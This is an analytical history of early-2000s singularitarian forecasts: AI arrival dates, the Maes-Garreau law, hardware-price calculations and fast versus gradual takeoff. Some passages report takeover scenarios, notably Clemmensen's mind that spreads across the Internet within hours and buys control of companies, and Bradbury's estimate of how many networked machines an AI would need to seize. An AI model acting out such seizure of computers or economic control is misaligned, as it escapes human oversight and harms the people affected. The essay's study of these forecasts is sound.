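Yudkowsky warned him not to count on escaping the mortgage, because the singularity could still come as late as 2020. But he said that 2025, "never mind 2035", now seemed ridiculously late.

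The two earlier dates come only from Fehlinger's memory, and he marked the first with "IIRC" ("if I recall correctly"). Yudkowsky didn't dispute them, but they are hard to match to his writing. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, part of a project that collects evidence about AI forecasts, finds a date of 2021 in the calculation in "Staring into the Singularity". The date 2035 does appear in the 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes, but as the year when a graph of the smallest objects people can manipulate reaches the size of an atom. Fehlinger may have confused a date for nanotechnology with one for the singularity.

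Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the change. The first was that he had worked out how to build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary PCs, and another was that he had lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power. Both relied on untested theories.

His third reason was that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. Cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of ideas about the singularity had also beaten his expectations, though by less. Faster nanotechnology brought forward the date by which he needed AI, but it isn't obvious why it should also bring forward the date when he expected it. One possible link is the brute-force seed AI, which could run as soon as nanotechnology provided the computers. He didn't say whether he meant this, and he may simply have let the deadline influence his forecast.

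The last reason was a change in the question he was asking, rather than anything technological. He had stopped asking himself how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, and had started asking when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity. He was in his early twenties and would not retire until the 2040s, so even a date at the late end of his range, such as 2035, would make a pension pointless. But someone who wants to be sure of finishing something in time has to plan around the early end. Some of the apparent move from 2025 to 2008 could therefore come from his focusing on a different part of the same range.

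The Singularity Institute published a very similar guess. In the version that Garfinkel quotes and dates to 2001, the AI in the last of the three stages of the Institute's seed AI plan would pass human level at some point from 2005 to 2020, with 2008 or 2010 the most likely dates. In the next sentence, which Garfinkel's essay leaves out, the Institute calls this only a guess and says it depends heavily on funding. Even with that important qualification, the guess was bold because it was about the Institute's own program, whereas most of the other estimates would have come true if anyone had built the AI.

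Yudkowsky gave his most precise estimate in October 2001. Spike Jones, who expected to wait about fifty years, had asked what to call people who made no plans more than eight or ten years ahead. Clemmensen suggested that members differed mainly in the dates they expected. He said that he still expected the singularity in 2006, that he thought Yudkowsky expected it in 2008, and that most "mainstream" projections were for 2020 to 2050, though newer ones seemed to be moving closer. Yudkowsky objected to being given a single year. He wrote that his estimate was a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020, assuming that the Institute existed and that world events went on more or less as usual.

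The phrase "below 5% at 2020" seems to mean the chance of a singularity in 2020 or later, rather than in 2020 alone. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that 2005 to 2020 covered nine-tenths of the probability, which leaves about 5% on each side. Without an organized effort, he would extend the range to 2025, but no further. He called a singularity in 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for unless a nuclear war or a violent revolt against technology intervened. He was still giving the range of 2005 to 2020 in January 2002.

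He later said he had set the range by starting from his real guess, around 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until a date beyond them no longer seemed very likely. Psychologists have found that ranges made by adjusting from a best guess tend to be too narrow.

Yudkowsky's dates hardly changed between the beginning of 2000 and October 2001, but he came to judge their likelihood very differently. *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as a goal, while stating that it was not the most likely date, and gave 2020 as the date AI would arrive without special effort. By October 2001, his forecast peaked near 2010, and he thought 2020 was almost too late to consider. Meanwhile, the Institute had gained a tax exemption and a longer design document, but had not started its AI project.

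### Lias's warning

In October 2000, in a thread about Yudkowsky's claims, Andrew Lias told the Extropians list that it was foolish to assert that an intelligence explosion would happen before any given date. He thought it might happen by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow if some obscure line of research succeeded. The AI community had "repeatedly embarrassed itself" with overconfident estimates, he wrote, and as a result many outsiders considered the field a joke, whatever the merits of any particular research. Lias still thought the singularity might well come in his lifetime, and the prospect frightened him so much that he would have lobbied to delay it if he had seen a safe way to do so.

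Leitl agreed about the history, and quoted a Lisp programmer who blamed AI companies for raising expectations they couldn't meet. But he found Lias's conclusion too harsh. He argued that people could still assign probabilities, provided no great disaster struck civilization. He thought a singularity tomorrow was extremely unlikely, but that the probability then rose quickly, peaked slightly after 2020, and was mostly gone long before 2520. He said he would be surprised if nothing had happened by 2050, and told Lias to call him at his home for the elderly if he was wrong, or to leave a note by the dewar, the flask in which cryonics companies keep frozen bodies.

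Leitl is right that someone can forecast the date without knowing it. Lias's point about the record is a good reason to give a wide range, as Leitl did. Yudkowsky drew more or less the opposite lesson from the risk of embarrassment. When Leitl joked a year later that 2040 or 2050 was a safe date for avoiding looking foolish, Yudkowsky replied that people who couldn't bear public embarrassment would end up planning for 2040 when the event was much nearer. He wrote that he was exposing himself "to the test of fire", and if he was wrong, he was wrong. His willingness to look foolish is admirable and makes his forecast unusually easy to check, but it isn't evidence for an early date.

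### Eder's price calculation

Dani Eder made the most explicit calculation on SL4, in a January 2003 thread called *Dating TEOTWAWKI* ("the end of the world as we know it"). Eder wanted to know when computers would become cheaper than people for general design work.

He put the computing power of a human brain at between 100 and 100,000 teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second. He valued a machine that did the work of one design engineer around the clock at about $3 million. He gave no derivation for this figure, but a plausible one is that the machine would work about four times as many hours as an engineer. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, the machine does about $600,000 worth of work a year, or $3 million over five years.

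Dividing the value of the machine by the power of the brain gives the price at which the machine breaks even:

- $3 million / 100 teraflops = $30,000 per teraflop
- $3 million / 100,000 teraflops = $30 per teraflop

Eder thought these prices were 5 and 20 years away, which puts them in 2008 and 2023. He added seven years for people to put the machines to good use, and got 2015 to 2030.

The two prices differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten halvings. Eder allowed fifteen years between them, so he was assuming the price of computing halved every eighteen months. At that rate, an input wrong by a factor of ten moves the answer by only five years. This partly answers Michael LaTorra's reply that the guesses were too uncertain to pin down a date. LaTorra also thought the seven years might be too long, and pointed to a *Scientific American* article about a program that ran on a thousand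 Pentium chips and used simulated evolution to reinvent fifteen patented designs, six of them patented since January 2000.

Graphics card prices give a rough check on Eder's forecast. In June 2008 AMD launched the Radeon HD 4850 at $199, with a peak speed of one teraflop. A hundred of them, enough for Eder's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, cost about $20,000, far below the $3 million he allowed. In September 2020 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080 at $699, with a peak of nearly 30 teraflops. At about $23 per teraflop, enough cards for his higher estimate cost about $2.3 million. Complete machines cost more than their cards, and programs rarely run at peak speed, so the second date might be a few years later. Even so, Eder forecast prices very well, and was if anything slightly cautious.

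His forecast failed even with his low estimate of the brain's computing power. Hardware of that power was cheap by 2008, and seven years later nobody had a machine that could replace a design engineer. Either matching the brain takes more than 100 teraflops, or people did not know how to program the machine. His calculation has no term for software. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) cite an earlier posting of Eder's, from 1994, as an example of a common type of forecast, in which AI arrives once computers reach some key level of power. They point out that this reasoning works only if AI needs no new insights, and that forecasters often omit that step. They argue that steady work on a known problem is fairly predictable, but nobody knows how to predict when a new insight will come.

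### Did they predict what they hoped to live to see?

Some people thought these dates reflected the forecasters' fear of death. In *Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea*, a 1993 talk in Linz, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab compared the years when people expected to upload their minds with the years when they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes did not publish the talk or keep her data.

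Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, turned this into a law in 2007. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, defines the point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The name also honours Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. Under the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall no later than that point. With a researcher's help, Kelly collected all the predictions of the singularity he could find and charted them against the predictors' birthdates. Half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of a hundred years.

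Half is less than "most", and a hundred years is a generous lifespan to assume. The data were also poor. Kelly's chart listed 2005 for Yudkowsky, which was the early end of his range and the date he had wished for, but his forecast peaked several years later. It listed 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued in 1997 only that superintelligence was plausible in the first third of the 21st century. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom added in 2008 that he didn't think this was more than 50% likely.

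Armstrong and Sotala tested more carefully whether people predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The predictor's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 of them, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Dates spread evenly over half a century would give about the same share. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between predictors' ages and the number of years they expected AI to take. If people put AI just before their own deaths, older people would give much shorter times.

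These results count against the pattern Maes described, in which predicted dates cluster near the end of the predictor's life. They don't refute Kelly's law as he stated it, because it requires only that the date fall within the predictor's lifetime. But that is a weak claim about young people. Yudkowsky could expect to live into the second half of the century, so nearly any date on the lists would have satisfied it.

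The singularitarians don't fit the clustering pattern either. On the Extropians list in October 2001, someone wondered whether young people expected faster change than people who had been adults for decades. Clemmensen answered that he was in his fifties and expected the singularity sooner than Yudkowsky did.

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not visibly helped, probably because forecasters get no feedback until the predicted date arrives.

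By this standard, Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of 2020 was conventional, at 21 years away. So were Leitl's forecast and Eder's, the latter with a midpoint 19 years away. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast was unusually near, peaking only seven to nine years ahead, with a midpoint of 2012, eleven years ahead. He had departed from the usual interval because of his own theory of how to build a mind, so the forecast is a fair test of how much that theory helped him predict the date.

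### The dates against the calendar

Nobody seriously thinks that AI smarter than humans, in the sense the group meant, existed by the end of 2020, so most of the predictions on the list were wrong. AI improved enormously after that, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the systems of late 2026 already meet that standard.

Clemmensen's date of 2006 passed without an AI anywhere near human level. Goertzel's date of 2016 did too, but it was conditional on people really trying, so it is hard to say how wrong he was. Yudkowsky's targets of 2005 and 2010 also passed, as did the day in January 2008. The missed targets show that his plans failed, but he did not present those dates as the most likely ones when he set them.

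In his forecast of October 2001, he put less than 5% of the probability after 2020, and the forecast failed. It was conditional on the Institute continuing to exist and on there being no nuclear war or revolt against technology, and those conditions were met. Even a careful forecaster should see a 5% event now and then, and repetitions of the range shouldn't count as separate mistakes because they concerned the same event. The miss was still serious, since someone who had given even odds to a date after 2020 would have assigned at least ten times as much probability to what happened.

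The Institute's guess about its own AI was less accurate, since the Institute never wrote the program. The guess was conditional on funding, which stayed small for years, but that was already the most likely outcome in 2001. The extension to 2025 was for a world with no organized drive toward the singularity, so it doesn't strictly apply. It would not have helped the forecast much anyway, because the systems of 2025 could do a great deal of intellectual work but still made elementary mistakes and could not replace people in most jobs.

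Yudkowsky's earliest dated forecast on the Extropians list was more accurate than his later ones. In 1999 he thought that without him, AI researchers would need until 2020 to reach the singularity. That was too early, but the date he considered most likely two years later, when he had a theory and an institute, was at least ten years earlier still.

The later ranges have not yet passed. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told a conference on applications of AI that he still held to his window of 2005 to 2030, barring catastrophe. That window and Eder's range both have four years left. Leitl's forecast, with a peak slightly after 2020 and a long tail toward 2050, has held up best so far, but its width also made it much harder to get wrong.

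## Does a fast takeoff imply an early date?

A fast takeoff does not imply an early date. The AI that the singularitarians expected had not arrived by the end of 2020, so they were wrong about the date. This is very little evidence about takeoff speed, because a takeoff can't begin until human-equivalent AI exists.

### Four combinations

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected both a fast takeoff, of a couple of weeks, and an early date, most likely 2008 to 2010.

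Spike Jones also expected a fast takeoff, but much later. In October 2001 Jones told the Extropians list that he was among those "who expect about 50 more years before a hard takeoff singularity". He had just compared singularitarians to Christians who await the end of the world, and called Yudkowsky perhaps the most "witnesslike" of them, apparently a reference to Jehovah's Witnesses. Yudkowsky, exasperated, replied that it was "pretty silly" to plan for anything after 2030. Both expected a hard takeoff and disagreed only about its date.

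Jones was fairly tentative about his view. In December 2001 he wondered whether an AI might try to stop other AIs from improving, much as some people want to turn back the advance of knowledge. He thought this might lead to a soft takeoff, or to several failed "Spikelets" before the real one. Other members chose dates between his and Yudkowsky's. A July 2002 message forecast a hard takeoff around 2027; a member posting as Spudboy100 attributed it to Harvey Newstrom.

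Goertzel combined an early date with a gradual takeoff. In *Webmind* (Goertzel 2001), an article he wrote just after his company of that name failed, he thought his team could finish a first version of its AI in 9 to 24 months if someone funded it. He expected that version to be much stupider than people overall. One that could compete with people might follow within a couple of years, and a dramatically smarter one within a few more. He thought the AI would probably need "years rather than hours" to go from deliberate self-modification to superhuman intelligence. Together, these estimates put human-equivalent AI at about 2005 and superintelligence around 2010. He expected superintelligence at about the same time as Yudkowsky, despite the slower takeoff, because he thought the takeoff would begin sooner.

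In a May 2002 essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel (2002) used "hard takeoff" for any rapid growth in which an AI rewrites its own code, and noted that believers' estimates of how long it would take ranged from minutes to years. A year later he described his own projection as "semi-hard" rather than soft.

Bill Hibbard (2003), a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, quoted that description on SL4 and gave a more gradual forecast. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, because he saw no real progress on connecting symbols to experience. He argued that a machine can't reason intelligently about horses unless the word "horse" is tied to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He expected the singularity to come years or even decades after the first intelligent machines, since engineers would meet further technical problems and the machines would need long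 experience to develop good judgment. He expected very rapid growth at the end of this period, and used the word "singularity" only for that. Kurzweil's forecast was also gradual, according to Yudkowsky, who heard him predict superhuman AI for 2029 but no great rupture until 2040.

| | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Yudkowsky, 2001: most likely 2008 to 2010, with a takeoff of a couple of weeks | Jones, 2001: a hard takeoff after about fifty more years |
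| **Gradual takeoff** | Goertzel, 2001: human-equivalent AI by about 2005 with funding, then a few years | Hibbard, 2003: perhaps decades, then years or decades more |

Some people had a view about speed without expecting any particular date. Max More, for example, doubted the jump from human-level to superhuman AI. In a passage that Yudkowsky reposted in 1998, More observed that most people who heard Vinge's idea readily accepted that jump but doubted that anyone could reach human-level AI.

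That September Vinge ranked the possibilities, while admitting that it was foolish to bet. He thought a "very hard takeoff" from a network of many small computers was the most likely, but he ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software.

### The prediction for 2006

In January 2002, Rafal Smigrodzki asked Yudkowsky on the Extropians list about a hard takeoff in 2006. He had earlier mentioned in passing that the singularity might come "as predicted in 2006", and Yudkowsky had answered that he knew of only Dan Clemmensen predicting this. In *When Singularity?*, Smigrodzki (2002) replied that he had thought the prediction was Yudkowsky's and had probably been confused by the quoting in other messages. He had found in the archives that Yudkowsky gave a range of 2008 to 2025 in January 2001, and he asked whether that had changed. Yudkowsky answered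 that his range was now 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015".

Smigrodzki seems to have combined Clemmensen's date with Yudkowsky's well-known view of takeoff speed. Even the range he found in the archives was slightly wrong, because it should have ended in 2020. Since Yudkowsky corrected only the date, a reader could easily have thought that the new range also described takeoff speed.

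Clemmensen joined in three days later, warning people to be very careful with his prediction because the year was arbitrary. In 1996 he had said that the singularity would happen within ten years, and 2006 was the end of that period. He still thought he was right, and claimed that everyone he knew of who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier. Yet the previous October he had told the list that he and his wife were still saving for retirement in about 2015 and for their youngest daughter's college education, which would start in 2008. He reasoned that the money would be meaningless if the singularity came first.

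### Why people ran the claims together

Clemmensen's argument shows how one belief about hardware could support both claims. He set it out in a 1996 paper that he thought was lost until the writer Damien Broderick reposted it to SL4 in *Paths to the Singularity* (2002). Clemmensen thought existing hardware was probably good enough and only the software was missing. He expected the first superhuman mind to be a collaboration between people and networked computers, with the people supplying goals and recognising patterns. He expected it soon because it would need no breakthrough in the science of the mind.

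The same hardware would also make the takeoff fast. Once the new mind existed, it could rewrite its own software and spread across the Internet "within a few hours at most", since the computers were already there. It would then buy control of suitable companies and order new machine tools. Clemmensen thought even a human-level intelligence could complete this second phase in three weeks.

If Clemmensen underestimated how hard the software would be to write, the singularity would come later than he predicted, but the computers needed for a fast takeoff would already exist when someone wrote it. An error about the hardware would cast doubt on both the early date and the fast takeoff. A missed date alone doesn't show which mistake he made.

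A seed AI could take off quickly even if it were finished decades late, but the plan to build one also made a fast takeoff and an early date seem like a single claim. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". To a team working on such a plan, finishing the program and watching it take off are the last two steps of the same project.

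In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) went further and wrote as if an early date followed from a fast takeoff. He contrasted the singularity with a "Transcension", his term for any fundamental change that technology brings to life and mind, however slowly. If the idea of the singularity is correct, he wrote, the singularity is near, whereas a Transcension might be 10,000 years away. This inference makes some sense for the singularity he had in mind, in which technology as a whole is already accelerating toward practically infinite speed. It doesn't work for a seed AI, which could take off just as fast in any century.

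Critics could make a similar mistake. In an essay on the politics of transhumanism, J. Hughes wrote that most Extropians had adopted "a form of millennial apocalyptic". Yudkowsky objected to the term as prejudicial in January 2002. It suggests an event that is near and sudden, so anyone who accepts it may well treat a missed date as evidence against the whole belief. Jones had made much the same comparison, but he was writing about dates, and he expected a hard takeoff himself.

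Goertzel later moved his predicted date back by more than twenty years without predicting a slower takeoff. According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he said in 2024 that human-level AI was three to eight years away and that superintelligence might follow "in a very short space of time". He could consistently change the date and still expect a fast takeoff, because no one had measured a takeoff in those years, but this also means that he had no better evidence for its speed.

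### How a delay can make the takeoff faster

A fast takeoff doesn't imply an early date, nor the reverse, but evidence about one can bear on the other. Nick Bostrom treated them as separate questions in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he considered when human-level AI will arrive and then how fast superintelligence will follow. In his later work, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises for a reading group, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort applied to making it smarter divided by the difficulty of doing so. The date isn't part of the formula, but an AI that arrives later may have more computers available for that effort. Yudkowsky had made this point in *Creating Friendly AI*, though without numbers.

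Suppose a human-equivalent AI needs one unit of computing power, and a project can afford one unit in 2010. If computing power doubles every two years and the software isn't ready until 2020, the same budget will by then buy 2^(10/2) = 32 units. The project could run 32 copies of the AI, or perhaps one copy 32 times as fast.

Suppose that reaching superintelligence requires ten years of work by one such AI at its 2010 speed, and that the work speeds up in proportion to the hardware. An AI that starts in 2010 finishes in about 4.3 years, in 2014, because computers keep improving while it works. One that starts in 2020 finishes in three and a half months. Delaying the software by ten years therefore delays superintelligence by only about six years, and shortens the takeoff from several years to a few months.

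These numbers assume favorable conditions for the AI. If the extra hardware comes as more machines rather than faster ones, and a tenth of the work must be done one step at a time, 32 machines speed it up only about eightfold. The result also depends on the doubling time. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows about 100-fold in ten years. IFLScience's *top computer scientist thinks super intelligent ai could be here by 2029* reports that at the 2024 talk Goertzel expected a single computer to match a human brain by 2029 or 2030 and all of human society 10 or 15 years later. That is about an eight-billion-fold increase, which would require computing power to double every four or five months.

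By the same reasoning, a late date like Jones's favors a hard takeoff more than an early date like Yudkowsky's does. If hardware doubles in power every two years, it becomes about 33 million times more powerful in fifty years. Jones did not make this argument, and it assumes that hardware keeps improving at that rate for the whole period.

The surplus builds up only if the hardware is ready before the software. If AI is late because computers are too slow, it will probably arrive when the best machines can only just run it, leaving little surplus. Hibbard thought connecting symbols to experience would take much faster computers than AI researchers were using, and Goertzel called the hardware of 2001 "barely adequate" for a complete AI. Both expected a gradual takeoff, although neither gave slow hardware as the reason.

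More hardware can also make the software easier to write. In his January 2002 message, Clemmensen described a "phase change" model in which computing capacity is a rich substrate that lacks only a single breakthrough. As the substrate improves, he wrote, the breakthrough it needs gets smaller. If so, somebody will probably succeed before a very large hardware surplus builds up, perhaps with a crude program that uses all the hardware available. In the example, such a program might occupy all 32 units in 2020. The AI would then have no spare computers, but it could free most of the ones it had by becoming more efficient, like the crude seed AI in Yudkowsky's 1998 theory.

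The difficulty of AI may instead make a late takeoff slower. In a September 1999 discussion on the Extropians list, one member argued that if intelligence is staggeringly complex and human-level minds can't understand how it works, AI will advance at a modest rate. Emlyn O'Regan replied that even if AI is really hard, people still have to consider what happens once it passes human level. He was right that a hard problem doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. But the other member also had a point, because if AI is late because minds are very hard to understand, the first human-equivalent AI may also struggle to understand its own mind, and so improve slowly. A delay is therefore evidence for both more spare hardware and harder software, which have opposite effects on the speed of takeoff.

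### Why a slow takeoff means earlier effects

Suppose two people agree that superintelligence will exist in 2030. If one of them expects a takeoff of two weeks, human-equivalent AI can arrive in 2030 as well. If the other expects a takeoff of twenty years, it has to arrive by 2010, and AI somewhat below human level, which could already do a lot of valuable work, has to come earlier still. For a given date of superintelligence, a slower takeoff means that AI changes the world sooner. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano later made this central to his case for a gradual takeoff.)

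A fast takeoff may show few signs beforehand. Clemmensen thought an individual or a small group could create a superintelligence without warning, so a few uneventful years were only weak evidence against a forecast like his. They were stronger evidence against a gradual takeoff that was supposed to end soon. Although a fast takeoff doesn't imply an early date, an early enough date can imply a fast takeoff. In 2005, with no human-equivalent AI in sight, anyone who still expected superintelligence by 2010 had to expect a takeoff of less than five years.

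Hibbard assumed a gradual takeoff when he argued for regulating AI. He expected machines to start surprising people with their intelligence, which would frighten many people and force politicians to act. He thought regulation before then would be counterproductive. He accepted that this plan would fail if the singularity came too quickly for the public and the government to respond. A later date would not by itself solve that problem, because a government that waited for clear signs of intelligent machines would have only two weeks to react to a two-week takeoff, whether in 2010 or 2050.

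## How did this differ from a gradual singularity driven by accelerating returns?

In the gradual view, a whole economy moves toward the singularity over several decades, and people change along with their machines. Kurzweil presented the best-known version of this view. Its one clear advantage over the hard takeoff was that it drew on a century of data.

### Kurzweil's curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that most forecasters extend the current rate of progress in a straight line, although the rate keeps rising. Each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. As a technology becomes more useful, people also spend more on improving it, which increases the growth rate itself.

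Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. These machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, but another has always taken over. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them.

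He also gave a simple model. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys, and suppose it is proportional to what people know about building computers. Knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power in use. With constant spending, this gives

dV/dt = kV

which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, at a rate n, then

dV/dt = k·e^(nt)·V

and the growth rate rises exponentially too. But V stays finite at every date, unlike in the halving series. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, explained that his metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole, not a point of infinity.

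The curve he fitted to the data rises very slowly by the standards of a hard takeoff. It reaches the power of one human brain for $1,000 around 2023 and the power of all human brains for the same price around 2049. In 2045 it still takes about eight months to double, so a thousandfold increase takes nearly seven years.

Kurzweil is best known for two dates that do not appear in the 2001 essay. He has often given 2029 as the year when AI will match people at every task, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), an essay by the engineer J. Storrs Hall, also describes 2029 as his consistent prediction. By 2045, sixteen years after human-level AI, he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, which is what he means by the singularity.

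The merger depended on robots the size of blood cells, which Kurzweil expected by about 2030. Billions of them would scan the brain from inside its capillaries, and engineers would copy the brain's methods into machines. Similar robots would connect people's neurons to computers. He thought the resulting intelligence would still be human because it would grow out of human civilization.

Kurzweil's position was stronger than the singularitarians usually acknowledged. He expected human-level machines to result from "millions of small advances", each of which pays for itself, so his forecast doesn't depend on one team having a great insight. At his own speech recognition company, every slightly better version sold more copies, and the three surviving firms in the market stayed close in quality. His dates are also fairly robust to mistakes about the brain. If each neuron turned out to be a thousand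 times more complex than he assumed, computers would match the brain only about nine years later than he predicted.

However, the growth rate has not kept rising as Kurzweil's curve required. The $199 graphics card from 2008 in the check on Eder's forecast was about 12 times better than the curve required for that year, but the $699 card from 2020 was about 45 times worse. These figures count one arithmetic operation as one of his calculations. Graphics cards do the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use several times faster, but that closes only part of the gap. His date of 2029 doesn't depend much on the exact curve, and it looks far less outrageous in late 2026 than it did in 2001.

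Parts of the essay are also in tension with a gradual singularity. Kurzweil wrote that a computer with human-level intelligence "will necessarily soar past it", partly because computers can copy skills to one another. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, who would improve their own minds until they made a century of progress in an hour. If researchers thought a thousand times faster and nothing else held them up, an eight-month doubling would take about six hours. Kurzweil could answer that his curve already includes the help engineers get from better machines, but its data come from a century in which humans did the thinking, so they can't show what happens when humans no longer do it.

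### What an observer would see

In November 1999, Billy Brown, a regular on the Extropians list, wrote there that the rapid change in Yudkowsky's scenario came from superhuman intelligence, and that nanotechnology was only a convenient tool. Without nanotechnology, he wrote, the singularity would still happen but would take a little longer. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected the singularity to come from many technologies speeding one another up.

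If Kurzweil was right, people would therefore see decades of evidence, as machines took on more work each year and economic growth climbed. He thought this had already started, citing American labor productivity, which had grown at 1.6% a year until 1994, then at 2.4%, and recently faster still. He denied that the boom of the 1990s was a bubble and calculated that share prices should triple. Instead they fell for most of the next two years, which shows how hard it is to recognize an accelerating trend from a few good years.

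Before a hard takeoff, people outside the project might notice nothing. In Yudkowsky's hopeful story about January 2008, nothing much happens for eight years. But *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a more visible approach, in which, a few years before the end, every computer has a personal AI and programmers openly discuss how to start the final step. Yudkowsky wrote that "It'll be a madhouse" if this happened in public and took any time at all.

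Clemmensen's 1996 paper, which Broderick reposted to SL4, combined gradual acceleration with a hard takeoff. Clemmensen thought progress was exponential, with occasional thresholds, such as printing and the computer, that raised its rate. Eventually, crossing one threshold would create an intelligence that could produce further thresholds in rapid succession. If this were right, an observer would see something like Kurzweil's curve until the last few weeks. A long record of smooth growth is therefore weak evidence against a hard takeoff, since both theories predict it.

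### Brown's plateaus

Brown had made a different case for a gradual singularity in December 1998, in an Extropians thread called "Challenge of Design Complexity". He argued that the more advanced a technology becomes, the more work it takes to improve. A self-improving AI would therefore need much better hardware to become superintelligent. It would probably need nanotechnology to build that hardware, but it would have to be nearly superintelligent already to design the nanotechnology. Brown expected sudden jumps, such as the first sentient AI, but thought each would lead only to "a new plateau while you wait for the rest of your tech base". He thought the overall pace would keep rising, and that the singularity would look like another day of steady progress to the people doing the work.

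In a follow-up, Brown explained that any narrow field that pulls ahead eventually needs advances from an unrelated one and has to wait for them. He thought a century or two of accelerating progress would pass before unenhanced humans could no longer cope, unless somebody found a way to increase intelligence. He summarized this in a formula:

Progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) / (T × C)

R is the resources available to each researcher, P the number of researchers and I their average intelligence. T is the current level of technology, and C is the time and effort it takes researchers to communicate.

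If progress means the rate at which T rises, the formula can produce almost any kind of takeoff. When everything except T stays fixed, technology grows only as the square root of time, as in Hines's third model. When R and I both rise in proportion to T, growth is exponential. If C also falls in inverse proportion to T, growth reaches infinity in finite time. Brown's plateaus therefore depend on how much an AI can improve without outside help, which the formula doesn't specify.

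Leitl (1998), in *Challenge of Design Complexity*, disputed the premise that complexity requires ever more engineers. He pointed out that living things are far more complex than anything people make, yet nobody designed them. Engineers could similarly breed designs in a fast simulator, and a computer made of identical simple cells would need much less design work than Brown supposed. This is a good reply to the premise, but breeding designs takes a great deal of computation, which Leitl wrote that nanotechnology would make cheap. Brown was asking how an AI would get through the period before nanotechnology, so the reply partly assumes what it needs to show. Leitl thought he might manage such a design in a few decades.

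Hanson objected to Brown from the other side, because he saw no acceleration in the economic or patent data. In the same thread, he quoted an answer from Yudkowsky that also applies to Brown. Yudkowsky had drawn an early form of his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, and added that a more intelligent mind can see improvements it previously missed. An AI whose progress had stalled might therefore find a way to continue without waiting for anyone. This ability would not help if the AI had to wait for a chip factory, so much of the disagreement comes down to whether existing computers are enough for superintelligence.

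Brown didn't hold firmly to his conclusion. In January 1999 he listed four scenarios and thought a "hard takeoff" most likely, though he also gave some weight to a single AI taking control of humanity's future. By a hard takeoff he meant that the first nanotechnology would make nearly every industry improve as fast as the computer industry, and that superintelligence would follow within a decade, possibly much sooner. By most members' usage, this is closer to a soft takeoff, since a whole society brings it about. Ten days later Brown called an "instant singularity" not very likely. That September he still thought slow progress somewhat more likely than fast.

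### Vinge's preference

Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff but did not think it was the most likely kind. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined a soft takeoff as one that takes years, so that people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. A random, innocent experiment or the climax of an arms race might set off a hard takeoff.

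To make a soft takeoff more likely, Vinge wanted more public research on amplifying human intelligence. Thousands of researchers were already working on this, many without thinking about the singularity. He claimed that enhanced researchers might keep up with events and have some control over them, but not that the research would slow the transition. He took seriously an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who had argued that humans carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history in their brains, while designers could build machines without it.

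In 1998, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of a 2007 talk, Stewart Brand reports that Vinge still expected AIs to pass humans "with shocking suddenness".

### Enough computing power, or too little

In May 2001 Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that there would be no slow singularity, and remarked that a significant faction considered the idea "silly". In his reply to Jones about getting nanotechnology by courier, he added that there were probably two possibilities for a seed AI built that year. Either the existing infrastructure would be enough for a hard takeoff, superintelligence and nanotechnology, or it would be insufficient for the AI "to do anything but hum around", with no significant effect on society.

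Bradbury replied with an intermediate case. He estimated that a human brain performs 10^16 operations a second and that the Internet has 10^10 machines performing 10^9 each. On those figures, an AI would have to take over one machine in a thousand to match a single human. (With a billion machines, which is closer to the number at the time, it would need one in a hundred.) Bradbury argued that an AI of this size would improve only slowly, because humans don't understand their own minds well enough to redesign them and the AI would have no spare capacity to run many variants of itself and discard the failures. It would also have to save money before it could order anything from a laboratory.

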